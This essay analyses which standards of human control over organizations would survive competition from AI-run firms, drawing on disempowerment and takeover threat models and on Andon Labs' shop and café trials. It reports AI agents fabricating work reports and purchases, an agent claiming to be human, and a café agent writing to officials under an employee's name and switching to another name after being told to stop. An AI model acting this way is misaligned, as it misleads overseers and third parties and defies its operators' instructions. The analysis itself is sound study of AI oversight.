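# Which Standards of Human Control Would Survive Competition from AI-Run Organizations

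## AI-run and human-directed organizations, and four standards for them

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most of the operating and managerial decisions, whoever owns it. In a human-directed organization, people make those decisions or effectively steer them, even if AI does much of the work. Until recently, companies, ministries and armies were human-directed more or less by default, because only people could make the decisions. Software can now make some of them, so keeping people in charge has become a choice that takes time and costs money. Rivals that let AI decide save both, which raises the question of which standards of human control would survive the competition. This is part of a wider debate about gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over economies, states and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation.

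Suppose two insurers sell the same home policy. At one, claims examiners can overrule the software and a manager can switch it off. The other has no one in either role, and its policy is cheaper. In 2025, the consulting firm BCG described a hypothetical rival of this kind, with no employees, premiums 50% lower and settlements within minutes. The 50% is not an estimate. BCG's reasoning is that an AI-only firm avoids wages, benefits and office leases and pays instead for computing, which gets cheaper every year.

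Most of that saving comes from automating the work, though, and the insurer with people in charge can do that too. The cost of a standard is the difference in costs between an AI-run insurer and an equally automated one that keeps the standard. That difference could be far smaller than the one between the two premiums.

### Owning, setting goals, deciding, executing

Most organizations fall somewhere between the two ends of the scale, which concerns who decides how to pursue an organization's goals. They are easy to misplace because people tend to confuse this role with three others: owning the organization, setting its goals, and carrying out the decisions. An insurer is AI-run if software sets the premiums, picks the contractors and refuses the claims, even if its shareholders are people, its founders told it to sell home policies at a profit, and human contractors inspect the burst pipes.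 A hospital is human-directed if doctors choose the treatment, even if software reads every scan and drafts every letter.

For the foreseeable future, an AI-run firm would also be human-owned. BCG points out that no jurisdiction treats an AI system as a legal person, so it cannot sign binding documents or take on fiduciary duties (legal duties to act in someone else's interest). BCG expects human founders to define such a firm's mission and sign its documents.

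The line between setting goals and making decisions is less clear. An owner who says only "make a profit" leaves nearly every decision to the software, while one who provides forty pages of underwriting rules has already made most of the decisions, and the software applies them.

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, shows how confused the roles can get in practice. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent, meaning a language model that uses tools such as email, a browser and a payment card over many steps. The shop's website advertised an "AI-owned boutique" and was signed "Luna, Owner". The real owner, through a subsidiary, is the startup Andon Labs, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog under Luna's name, claims that Luna owns the shop's outcomes, but in an interview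 with Sherwood News, Luna answered that Andon Labs owns them. Both statements are weak evidence. Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff.

### What AI systems have run so far

Andon Labs sets up businesses like this one to find out how far AI agents can go. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor that backed it, promises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage".

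The first of these businesses was a vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic, in early 2025. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. By the end of 2025, newer models were running the machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the company. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson now doubts that humans could run it much better. But he concedes, in an interview reported in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), that the agents do best where the operation is simplest.

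A shop is a less simple case. Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the goods, prices and branding, decided when the shop would open, and recruited a mural painter and the employees, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). SFist (2026) reported that Luna reached opening day without having scheduled anyone to work. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna refers broken tools and strategic questions to a "Board", evidently its overseers at Andon Labs. A separate automated system compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions and alerts the lab's staff, who can step in.

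The best-documented decision at the shop is a dismissal that Andon Labs made public in August 2026. It was less Luna's decision than the headlines suggested. A worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

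Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *Time*, describes an even larger human role in the dismissal. Luna at first advised only a formal warning. It moved to dismissal after the staff member told it about several earlier warnings and asked what Andon Labs itself called a "leading question". Stan's account differs slightly, with Luna issuing warnings and arranging extra training for months beforehand. Both accounts give the impression that Luna would have left the matter unresolved on its own. In July, another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as "no issue".

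By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The $60,000 figure comes from an SFGate reporter, excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), who concluded that Luna "still needs human beings to rubber stamp" its decisions. The same page quotes a clerk who told *IEEE Spectrum* that it is almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asks him to remove it. He still calls Luna a "decent manager", mostly because it is flexible about time off.

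The Stockholm café, which opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent called Mona, spent its money faster. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* put sales at a little over $5,700 in the first weeks, with less than $5,000 of the starting budget left. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen. It also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials answer humans sooner. When the lab told it to stop, it used another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The café did pass a Swedish labour inspection.

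The programmer Simon Willison objects to experiments of this sort because they take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. Police officers had to send the sketch back, and suppliers received emails headed "EMERGENCY" whenever Mona tried to undo an order. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, wants a human operator to stay in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people. His objection matters for any comparison of costs, because a business that saves on supervision and leaves strangers to deal with its errors looks cheaper than it is.

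HurumoAI, the startup that the journalist Evan Ratliff founded for his podcast *Shell Game*, sits closer to the human-directed end. Ratliff was chief executive jointly with an agent called Kyle, and other agents held the posts of technology chief, head of sales and marketing, head of human resources and junior sales associate. They ran daily operations, with the main aim of building an app. They produced a working prototype within three months, and the app found some users, but by May 2026 the company had earned nothing. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, lists what went wrong:

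- The technology chief reported a 40% gain in mobile performance when no development work had taken place. Kyle invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment. Ratliff put the share of pure invention at about 10% of what the agents told him, and each invention then stayed in their memory as fact.
- One agent dismissed the company's human intern by voicemail and afterwards messaged her as if she still worked there.
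- A joke about a company offsite set off more than 150 messages in two hours, until Ratliff shut the agents down.
- The agents generally stopped working unless he kept prompting them.

Ratliff ended up with more work as the only human executive because he had to check whether each piece of reported work had been done. Andon Labs found the same fault in a trial with about 25 *Fortune* journalists, where an agent handling many simultaneous requests recorded purchases it had not made. False reports are a particular problem for human oversight because a manager who supervises through reports relies on their accuracy.

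In April 2026 Anthropic let agents bargain over real goods on behalf of 69 employees, and they closed 186 deals without human intervention, though this was a market between individuals, not an organization. In September Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform its own businesses run on, to outsiders through a waiting list. The user sets a direction and may step in at any level, and the agents do the rest with email, telephone, browser and bank access. The businesses on Pion still lose money, according to the Russian report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026). This seems to conflict with the vending machine's profit, unless the loss is for all the businesses combined.

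BCG wrote in 2025 that no true AI-only firm existed, meaning one with no human employees. The Andon Labs businesses do not contradict this, since Petersson claims only that they have no human "decision-makers". Even that claim is false for the dismissal, because people at the lab raised the issue, supplied facts and made the final decision. It is much closer to true for stock and prices. A single organization can therefore be AI-run for one kind of decision and human-directed for another, and labeling the whole organization as one or the other hides who made a particular decision, which matters most to the person it affects.

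None of these trials took place under competitive pressure, either. Andon Labs covers the losses, and its founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup. The trials are decent evidence of what agents could do in 2026, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI-run firm would beat a human-directed one.

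### Four standards and one refused claim

Suppose an insurer refuses a policyholder's claim for a floor ruined by a burst pipe. Depending on how the insurer works, the refusal can meet any one of four standards and fail the other three.

*Control* requires that the organization's actions respond to the reasons of identifiable people who can direct and stop it (philosophers divide this into two conditions, tracking and tracing). Suppose the head of claims decided that water damage needs a plumber's report, watches how the software applies her rule, and can suspend it at any time. The refusal then follows her policy and meets this standard, even though the insurer gives the policyholder no reason, hears no appeal, and bears none of the loss if the refusal was wrong.

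*Answerability* requires an identifiable person or body to give the actual reasons for a decision when asked. Suppose an insurer's software refuses a claim because it dated the leak to the week before the policy began. Nobody could have directed or stopped the software, but a named officer must look up why it refused and tell the policyholder. A plausible explanation written afterwards would not meet the standard. The policyholder learns the reason but can't act on it, because the refusal is final and the insurer owes nothing for a mistake.

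Under *contestability*, people affected by a decision can challenge it and have it changed. The policyholder sends in photographs, a second program reassesses the file, and the insurer pays for the floor. No person steered either decision, no one can explain the first, and the insurer does not pay for the mould that spread in the three months between the two decisions.

*Outcome accountability* means that the organization bears the cost of the harm it causes, however it reached the decision. For example, a regulator might audit the year's refusals and make the insurer compensate policyholders for the full loss from every wrong one, including mould. The insurer meets this standard by paying, even if nobody directs the software, explains the refusal or reopens the file on request.

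In insurance, contestability and outcome accountability look more alike than they are, because the disputed decision is itself about money. When a worker is dismissed, a successful challenge can return the worker to the job, while outcome accountability gets the worker compensation but not the job.

An organization can meet all four standards, and they support one another to a degree (an appeal is more likely to succeed when the person knows the real reasons for the decision). But each has its own costs. Control requires staff with authority and the time to use it, and answerability requires records that someone can interpret. For an insurer, contestability means paying for second reviews and reversed decisions, and outcome accountability means paying in proportion to the harm it does. Competition could therefore eliminate one standard without eliminating the others.

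### Four ways to lose a standard

Erosion is the loss of a standard through competition, and it takes four forms. In open abandonment, an organization publicly drops the standard, as when an insurer announces that no person reviews its claims any more. In nominal compliance, the rule stays on paper but people stop doing the work it requires, as when an examiner still signs every refusal but spends four seconds on each. In redefinition, organizations keep the term but change its meaning, so that "human oversight" once meant an examiner for each file and now means a director who looks at a monthly dashboard. In the fourth form, the organizations that keep the standard decline, as when an insurer with examiners loses its customers and closes without ever having weakened a rule.

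These forms have to be detected in different ways. A survey of written policies would reveal open abandonment but miss nominal compliance, since the policy has not changed. Someone would have to watch how the examiners spend their day to find nominal compliance. An observer can recognize redefinition only by remembering what the word used to require. Even a careful observer who visits every insurer still in business can miss decline, because each insurer may keep its original standard while the share of all claims that people decide falls towards zero.

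## The argument that competition removes human oversight

If an insurer without claims examiners grows a little faster each year than one that keeps them, human oversight of claims declines without anyone deciding to end it. (Oversight here means the work people do to direct, check and stop an organization, which is the work that the standard of control requires.) Several writers on AI risk expect the same thing to happen across whole economies and between states. None of them sets the argument out in quite this form, but it has five premises:

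1. Organizations differ in how much human oversight they keep.
2. Oversight lowers an organization's performance relative to its rivals.
3. Organizations that perform better grow, or others copy them, fast enough to matter.
4. Nothing cancels their advantage, whether laws, customers, strikes or agreements among rivals.
5. When people lose oversight of organizations, they lose influence over the future.

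### Firms, states and the Production Web

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people's work and cooperation. They expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then probably be at a serious disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. Their executive summary is more certain, predicting that those who resist this competitive pressure will eventually be displaced by those who don't.

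The paper lists other incentives too. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, and software comes with few equivalent costs. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they also stop investing in the skills for it. Cheap copying and lighter regulation are reasons to give the work to software, but not to dismiss the examiner who can overrule it. The loss of skills affects oversight only indirectly, because an insurer that stops training examiners will eventually have nobody competent to overrule the software.

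Kulveit and colleagues expect that, in competition between states, governments that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation will fall behind those that give AI systems more power. They add that AI administrators would be cheaper and quicker than human ones and, if the government keeps control of them, would not take bribes, build up their own power bases or refuse orders out of conviction. This last incentive differs from the pressure to keep up with rivals, because a ruler who replaces officials with obedient software gains control. The officials and the citizens who relied on their discretion lose it.

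The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the argument earlier, through a set of stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He imagines technology companies selling "management assistant" software that does most of a manager's job, including settling conflicts among staff. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, trade more and more with each other until they form a "Production Web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace nearly all their workers, with generous retirement packages, and stop using human-run banks because they are too slow. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal cases against the companies are hard to bring because their goods are so cheap and plentiful.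 Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

In Critch's version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and the ending is the same. In version 1c, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend, why, and how society will benefit. Some countries relax these rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries then loosen their rules or decline in importance. Of the three versions, 1c is the most relevant to the survival of standards. In it, governments try to enforce something close to answerability, and they fail because they too are competing with each other.

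The variations are meant to show that it doesn't matter who automates first. Critch describes the competitive pressure to produce as a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that tends towards the same result whichever people or firms carry out each step. His everyday example is that a group walking to a restaurant will still get there if one member wanders off or a different person takes the lead. The stories illustrate how competition could work like this, but they are not evidence that it would, since the same author wrote all the endings.

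Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies evolutionary logic to AI agents. Natural selection occurs in any population whose members vary, whose later members resemble earlier ones, and in which some variants spread faster than others. None of this requires genes. AI agents would vary because their users give them different goals and limits. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, while another might only tell its agent to avoid getting caught. Later agents would resemble earlier ones because developers copy and modify whatever worked before. Agents with looser limits have more options, so they tend to do better and spread. In Hendrycks's scenario, people check the AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years with nothing to correct, companies drop the checks to save effort.

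Hendrycks mostly asks which AI agents will spread, and he concludes that selfish ones will. The argument about oversight doesn't require selfish agents. It could hold even if every agent behaved well, as long as the organizations that checked their agents less did better. It does assume that organizations differ in how much they check, but this is a plausible assumption. Hendrycks considers a world in which one well-meaning laboratory supplies everyone with the same AI, which he thinks is highly improbable. Even in that world, two insurers could buy identical software and employ different numbers of examiners to check its work.

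### When a check pays for itself

The claim that oversight lowers performance is much less certain, at least for now. Suppose an insurer spends $20 to have an examiner review each insurance claim decided by software, and each wrong decision she catches would have cost it $2,000. The review saves money if she catches mistakes in more than 1% of claims. If she catches them in 3%, dismissing her would save the insurer $20 per claim but lose it an average of $60.

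By this test, the AI agents that ran small businesses in 2025 and 2026 still needed supervision. An AI technology chief that reports development work that never took place is expensive to leave unsupervised. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this, because they are forecasting what AI systems will *eventually* do better. Their premise may be false today and true in a few years. They do not measure what oversight costs a firm.

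If the error rate falls below 1%, the examiner in this example costs more than she saves, and the companies in Hendrycks's scenario are right to drop their checks. But when errors are rare and very expensive, a long run of clean files is weaker evidence than it looks. If a mistake cost $2 million instead of $2,000, the examiner would save as much as she costs at an error rate of one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the software's error rate was lower than that, the insurer would need about 300,000 checks in a row without an error, and few managers would wait that long.

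The impatient manager may look successful. Suppose the true error rate is two in 100,000 and the insurer handles 10,000 claims a year. Without examiners it saves $200,000 a year but loses $2 million about once every five years, which leaves it $200,000 a year worse off on average. In most years, however, it outperforms its supervised rival. Competition over a few years could therefore remove oversight that was worth having, and the premise that oversight lowers performance would falsely appear to be true. This would be less likely if the firm's investors looked at long-run risk, but they have as little data as the manager.

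These sums assume that the examiner catches the errors and that the insurer pays for the ones she misses. They also leave out delay, which Critch emphasizes. In the online discussion of his stories, he described an automated chief executive that at first consults its board regularly. The board comes to see the meetings as slow and bureaucratic and tells the system to manage without them. A day's delay hardly matters for a claim about a ruined floor, but it could put a securities trading firm out of business. The disadvantage from oversight therefore probably differs greatly between industries. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI labour may become too fast, extensive and complicated for people to oversee closely. In that case, oversight would fail even without competition.

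### How fast better performers spread

Suppose that unsupervised insurers start with 10% of a market, and that both they and the supervised insurers grow continuously at constant rates. Call the difference between the two growth rates *g* and the unsupervised share of the market *s*. After *t* years,

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{0.1}{0.9}\,e^{gt}$$

The unsupervised insurers reach half the market when the exponential term equals 9, which takes about 2.2/*g* years. That is about 44 years if they grow 5 percentage points a year faster, and about 7 years if they grow 30 points faster. Going from half the market to 90% takes equally long.

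Five percentage points of annual growth is already a lot to gain from dropping oversight alone. If a firm needs a dollar of capital for every dollar of annual sales and reinvests everything it saves, it would have to save 5% of its sales by removing its overseers to grow that much faster. And 44 years is long enough for lawmakers to intervene several times, or for the technology to change so much that the growth rates no longer apply.

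Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their owners want), replied to Critch with a related calculation about an owner who saves 95% of income when the average is 99%. He estimated that the owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, which would take roughly 300 years at 3% growth a year. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third, which makes his point stronger. Critch agreed that supporting human life costs very little in the long run. He worried about the early years of competition between several AI powers, when each small advantage might be too subtle to alarm regulators but their total could be large.

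There is also evidence that firms with real handicaps last a long time. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (2007), the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 management practices. Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable. Yet many badly managed firms were still in business, especially where competition was weak or where a family had passed control to the eldest son. An insurer whose only handicap was its examiners' wages might survive just as well.

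It is unclear how far this carries over to human oversight. A firm can stop checking claims immediately, without the learning that makes good management hard to copy. Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), argued that successful practices can spread through an industry even if nobody understands why they succeed. Profitable firms survive and others imitate what they appear to be doing, so a practice can spread without any firm going out of business.

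The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to extend natural selection beyond biology, separates selection (some types of organization grow and others shrink) from change within organizations, which includes imitation. Let *z* be the share of an insurer's claims that people oversee, and let *w* be the factor by which the insurer grows in a year. For insurers that start at equal size, the change in the average is

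$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures change within insurers. Suppose there are only two insurers, equal in size. One oversees every claim and grows by 5% in a year, while the other oversees none and grows by 10%. Selection reduces the overseen share of all claims from 50% to about 48.8% that year. If the supervised insurer also copies its rival by dropping a tenth of its checks, the share falls by almost five more points. The 44 years in the growth example are therefore a poor guide if firms readily imitate each other.

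Imitators can copy the wrong trait, though. The fast-growing insurer probably differs from its rivals in its prices, advertising and software as well as in its lack of examiners, and an outsider can't easily tell which of these caused its growth. Imitation can also restore oversight. If an unsupervised insurer collapses after one enormous mistake, the others may hire examiners. Hendrycks's requirement that later members of a population resemble earlier ones would then hold only loosely, because firms would drop their checks and later bring them back.

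### What could cancel the advantage

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence but none that would slow it, and that the public appears in them as more or less a bystander. He thinks organized resistance is far more likely. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, rebelled against power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike and demanded protective rules on AI. Jedlička notes that the workers affected now are often highly skilled and may be better able to organize than earlier ones.

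He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures. He therefore thinks a uniform worldwide loss of human influence is unlikely. He suggests that the worst disruption could be a "social singularity", in which people who expect advanced AI come into conflict before it arrives.

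This is a persuasive criticism of how these scenarios are constructed, but a less persuasive reason to think that oversight will last. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. To cancel the cost advantage of dropping oversight, resistance has to impose a comparable cost on the firms that have dropped it, for as long as they are saving money. A strike that ends in an enforceable contract can do this, but a riot generally can't.

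Kulveit and colleagues also consider opposing forces, devoting a section to the objection that states, markets and culture keep one another in check. They answer that influence between these systems can harm people as easily as help them. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. They also argue that using one system to correct another can move the problem from one to the other. If a state taxes AI profits and supports citizens who no longer earn wages, those citizens depend for their income on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue. And the incentives to replace people affect firms, governments and culture at the same time, so people can't count on any of them to correct the others.

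This shows that correction can fail, but not that it usually would. The tobacco example is also evidence that correction can succeed, since many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking despite the industry's money.

The researcher Tom Davidson is more optimistic that people could correct course. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that governments can regulate companies, that only a few states and companies lead in AI, and that trustworthy AI advisers could warn leaders of what was coming and help them reach agreements. He also thinks that because the process is gradual, people could respond as it unfolds, with a better understanding of it than they have now. This reply is weaker when oversight erodes because firms comply only in name or because the firms that keep it decline, since people may not notice in time.

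Davidson also makes the best case he can against his own view. Coordination might fail because hundreds of officials, company owners and senior laboratory staff would have to agree. Two states could also be unable to verify each other's AI, because one state's system would have to inspect the other's code and training data, and the other state would refuse for fear of spying. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power.

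Critch's version 1c relies on the same failure of coordination, because each country's rules hold only as long as enough other countries keep theirs. One participant in the discussion of his stories replied that the leading powers are few enough to bargain and rich enough to bear a large cost while staying ahead of smaller rivals. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Critch put the chance at 10% or more that, within this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, though this was what he would bet rather than the output of a model.

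The risk of extinction gives governments an unusually strong reason to cooperate, but most human oversight covers decisions that carry no such risk. Governments might well agree to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and do nothing about insurance claims, benefit decisions or dismissals. In those areas, something more ordinary, such as a national law or a lawsuit, would have to offset the competitive advantage of dropping oversight.

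### Owners who stop supervising and keep the proceeds

People might keep their influence even if oversight disappears. Davidson objects that he could compete by letting his AI systems make him as much money as possible "with 0 oversight". Competition gives owners a reason to stop supervising AI, but no reason to give it property. If people own all the capital, they receive the income from it, even if no one earns a wage. If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects these would fall close to the cost of the computing power the systems run on, because it is so easy to add more systems. He thinks governments could also tax those wages at more than 50%. He accepts that most people could lose out, since only a small fraction own significant capital. But he doubts that everyone would, including heads of government and AI company chiefs, unless the AI systems are misaligned.

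Christiano had already made a similar objection to the Production Web. He argued that a firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, trade in the same network and produce about as efficiently as any other firm. He asked when such a firm would begin to use its resources against its shareholders. If the companies in the story destroy what their owners need to live, he argued, their AI systems are badly misaligned, and this misalignment is the source of the danger.

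*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a more general idea behind this, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, people with similar resources and aligned AI could use an equivalent one. The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move can never hurt, so the first player could copy any winning strategy the second player had, which means the second player cannot have one. If the assumption holds, people who start with 90% of the world's resources can end up with about 90% of the influence by copying whatever works, including the removal of oversight, and deciding later how to use what they gain. Christiano examined ways the assumption could fail and thought misalignment was the most obvious. A commenter on his post suggested another. An AI that defers to its owner's short-term wishes might have to pass up strategies that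 are too subtle for the owner to understand.

Critch answered Christiano's objection to his stories by saying that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, a board tells its automated chief executive to hurry. The AI warns that skipping meetings with the board will make its decisions less faithful to what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Small departures then compound. Critch pointed out that 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is nowhere near 1. Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an AI that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board really wants to be a central case of misalignment.

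They disagree partly about the meaning of a word, but also about how much the meetings help keep an AI system faithful to its owner. If the system reliably pursues its owner's long-run wishes, the owner loses little by cancelling the meetings. If it is only roughly reliable, the meetings may be what keeps it faithful, in which case a market that puts firms that hold them at a disadvantage will make every firm's AI less faithful to its owner. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how good alignment turns out to be, which the theory of competition can't settle.

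Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that formal power may not remain real power. Medieval kings could spend the taxes collected for them, but although Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, he now has almost no say in the matter. Owners of AI-run firms might similarly keep legal title but lose control. Their property rights also depend on state enforcement, which would matter more once people had no wages to fall back on. A co-author added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Other commenters replied that such restrictions would limit AI systems at least as much as people, so the likely result is a few very rich owners, not powerful machines.

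Another commenter objected to the comparison with kings because kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded and James II was overthrown, and the commenter argued that later British monarchs gave way because they had seen the alternative. This history seems right, and it weakens the idea that owners would not notice they were losing power. It doesn't affect the point about property rights, since an owner's claim to the proceeds still depends on the state enforcing it.

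Davidson's owner also lacks the control that the standard for organizations requires, however rich she becomes. If she never looks at what her insurer does, neither her reasons nor anyone else's affect which claims it refuses, and the policyholder with the ruined floor gains nothing from the fact that a human receives the dividends.

### What the argument cannot do without

The argument therefore needs the premise that people lose their influence along with their oversight only for its larger conclusion, that humanity as a whole ends up disempowered, and not to show that competition erodes oversight. That premise looks doubtful unless AI is misaligned or owners' rights break down. Most people could still lose influence to a small group of owners, as Davidson accepts.

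The conclusion about oversight requires all of the other premises, but not equally strong versions of them. Hardly anyone disputes that organizations differ. Better performers can spread slowly and still spread widely if nothing interrupts the process, although a slow process leaves more time for an interruption. But the argument fails unless oversight is a lasting net disadvantage. Supervised organizations must lose more by checking than they save in avoided errors, without any law, contract or customer making up the difference. The same reasoning applies to answerability, contestability and outcome accountability.

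## When a costly standard survives competition

A simple inequality shows when a profit-seeking firm gains by keeping a standard. Let *c* be what the standard costs the firm in a year, *s* the losses it saves the firm, and *m* the profit on the extra business it brings in. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches and punishes the firm in a given year if it drops the standard, and *F* the penalty. Dropping the standard then costs the firm an average of *qF* a year in penalties, so the firm keeps it if

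$$c \le s + m + qF$$

This is a rough aid for comparing the four standards, not an established result. It assumes the firm cares only about its average profit and has a fair idea of all five quantities, which few firms do.

The term *s* covers only the firm's own losses. An examiner saves the insurer money when she stops an overpayment, but stopping a wrongful refusal costs it the price of a new floor, unless the policyholder would otherwise have sued. A standard can therefore prevent a lot of harm to other people and still have a low *s*.

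### One insurer, four standards

Suppose an insurer's software decides 1,000,000 claims a year and refuses 100,000 of them. Each standard saves the insurer $1m a year in losses and brings in $0.5m of extra profit. Dropping a standard carries a 5% chance each year of a $20m penalty, which averages $1m a year. These amounts add up to $2.5m, so a standard survives if it costs no more than $2.5m a year.

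| Standard | What the insurer pays for | Yearly cost | Survives? | What would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Six minutes of review per claim, at $40 an hour | $4m | No | A 15% chance of punishment, which raises the right-hand side to $4.5m |
| Answerability | Recorded reasons and audits | $0.5m | Yes | Costs more than five times as high |
| Contestability | $100 per appeal, with 10% of refusals appealed | $1m | Yes | Appeals against 60% of refusals, which would cost $6m |
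| Outcome accountability | $2,000 for each of 1,000 wrongful refusals | $2m | Yes | A shell company with only $0.5m to pay penalties |

These figures are made up, and *s* and *m* are the same for every standard only to isolate the effect of cost. In practice they would differ. Customers probably care more about being able to appeal than about an audit they never see, and an examiner catches some mistakes that a written reason would not reveal.

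The shell company limits *F*. A firm with $0.5m can't pay a $20m penalty, so *qF* falls from $1m to $25,000. The right-hand side falls to about $1.5m, which is less than the $2m cost of outcome accountability. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm it causes. Insurance regulators guard against this by making insurers hold capital, but most industries have no such rule.

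With no penalty, the right-hand side would be $1.5m. In this example, answerability and contestability would still survive because they pay for themselves. Outcome accountability would survive only if the chance of punishment were at least 2.5%, and control only if it were at least 12.5%.

Human control fails the condition by $1.5m a year, or $1.50 a claim. If the insurer's 900,000 successful claims average $2,000 each, it pays out $1.8 billion a year, and the shortfall is less than 0.1% of that. An insurer could bear this for decades. The condition shows which way competition pushes on a standard, but not how hard. When the pressure is this weak, a manager looking for costs to cut is a bigger threat to the examiners than a rival.

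A careless firm can look well run for years when penalties are rare, just as it can when errors are rare. An insurer that drops outcome accountability does worse on average than one that keeps it, but it has a 60% chance of going ten years without a penalty. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has little reason to worry, since the penalty will probably fall on a successor.

### Decisions, disputes and harms

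The cost of control grows with the number of decisions. If the insurer's business doubles, so does its bill for review, and if its software starts adjusting premiums every day as well as settling claims, there is far more to review. The cost of contestability grows with the number of people who dispute decisions, and the cost of outcome accountability grows with the harm the insurer does. Answerability falls in between, because the insurer has to store a reason for each decision, but storage costs very little and the auditors can work from a sample.

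These differences matter more as AI improves. Suppose better software reduces wrongful refusals from 1,000 a year to 100. Outcome accountability then costs $200,000 instead of $2m. Appeals probably become rarer too, although people also appeal against correct refusals, and software that writes appeals for free could make appeals much more common. Review still costs $4 a claim, however few mistakes the examiner finds. Control is therefore under the most pressure when the software is good, unless the remaining mistakes are very expensive.

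The standards also affect each other's costs. If the insurer has to compensate people for wrongful refusals, each one that an examiner prevents saves it $2,000. Examiners who prevented three quarters of the original 1,000 wrongful refusals would add $1.5m to *s*, just enough for control to survive at the 5% chance of punishment. So a firm that has to pay for the harm it does might keep some human review even if nobody requires it.

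### Whether anyone can check

The chance of punishment depends on whether outsiders can tell that a firm has dropped a standard. For human control, this is hard to tell. Reviewing each claim for four seconds instead of six minutes cuts the insurer's annual review cost from $4m to about $44,000, but the examiner's signature looks the same. A policyholder can easily tell whether the insurer gave a reason, heard an appeal or paid compensation, though not whether the reason was the real one. If a regulator can't verify the review, *q* for control may be well below the 5% in the example, and *m* will be low too, because customers are unlikely to pay extra for something they can't check.

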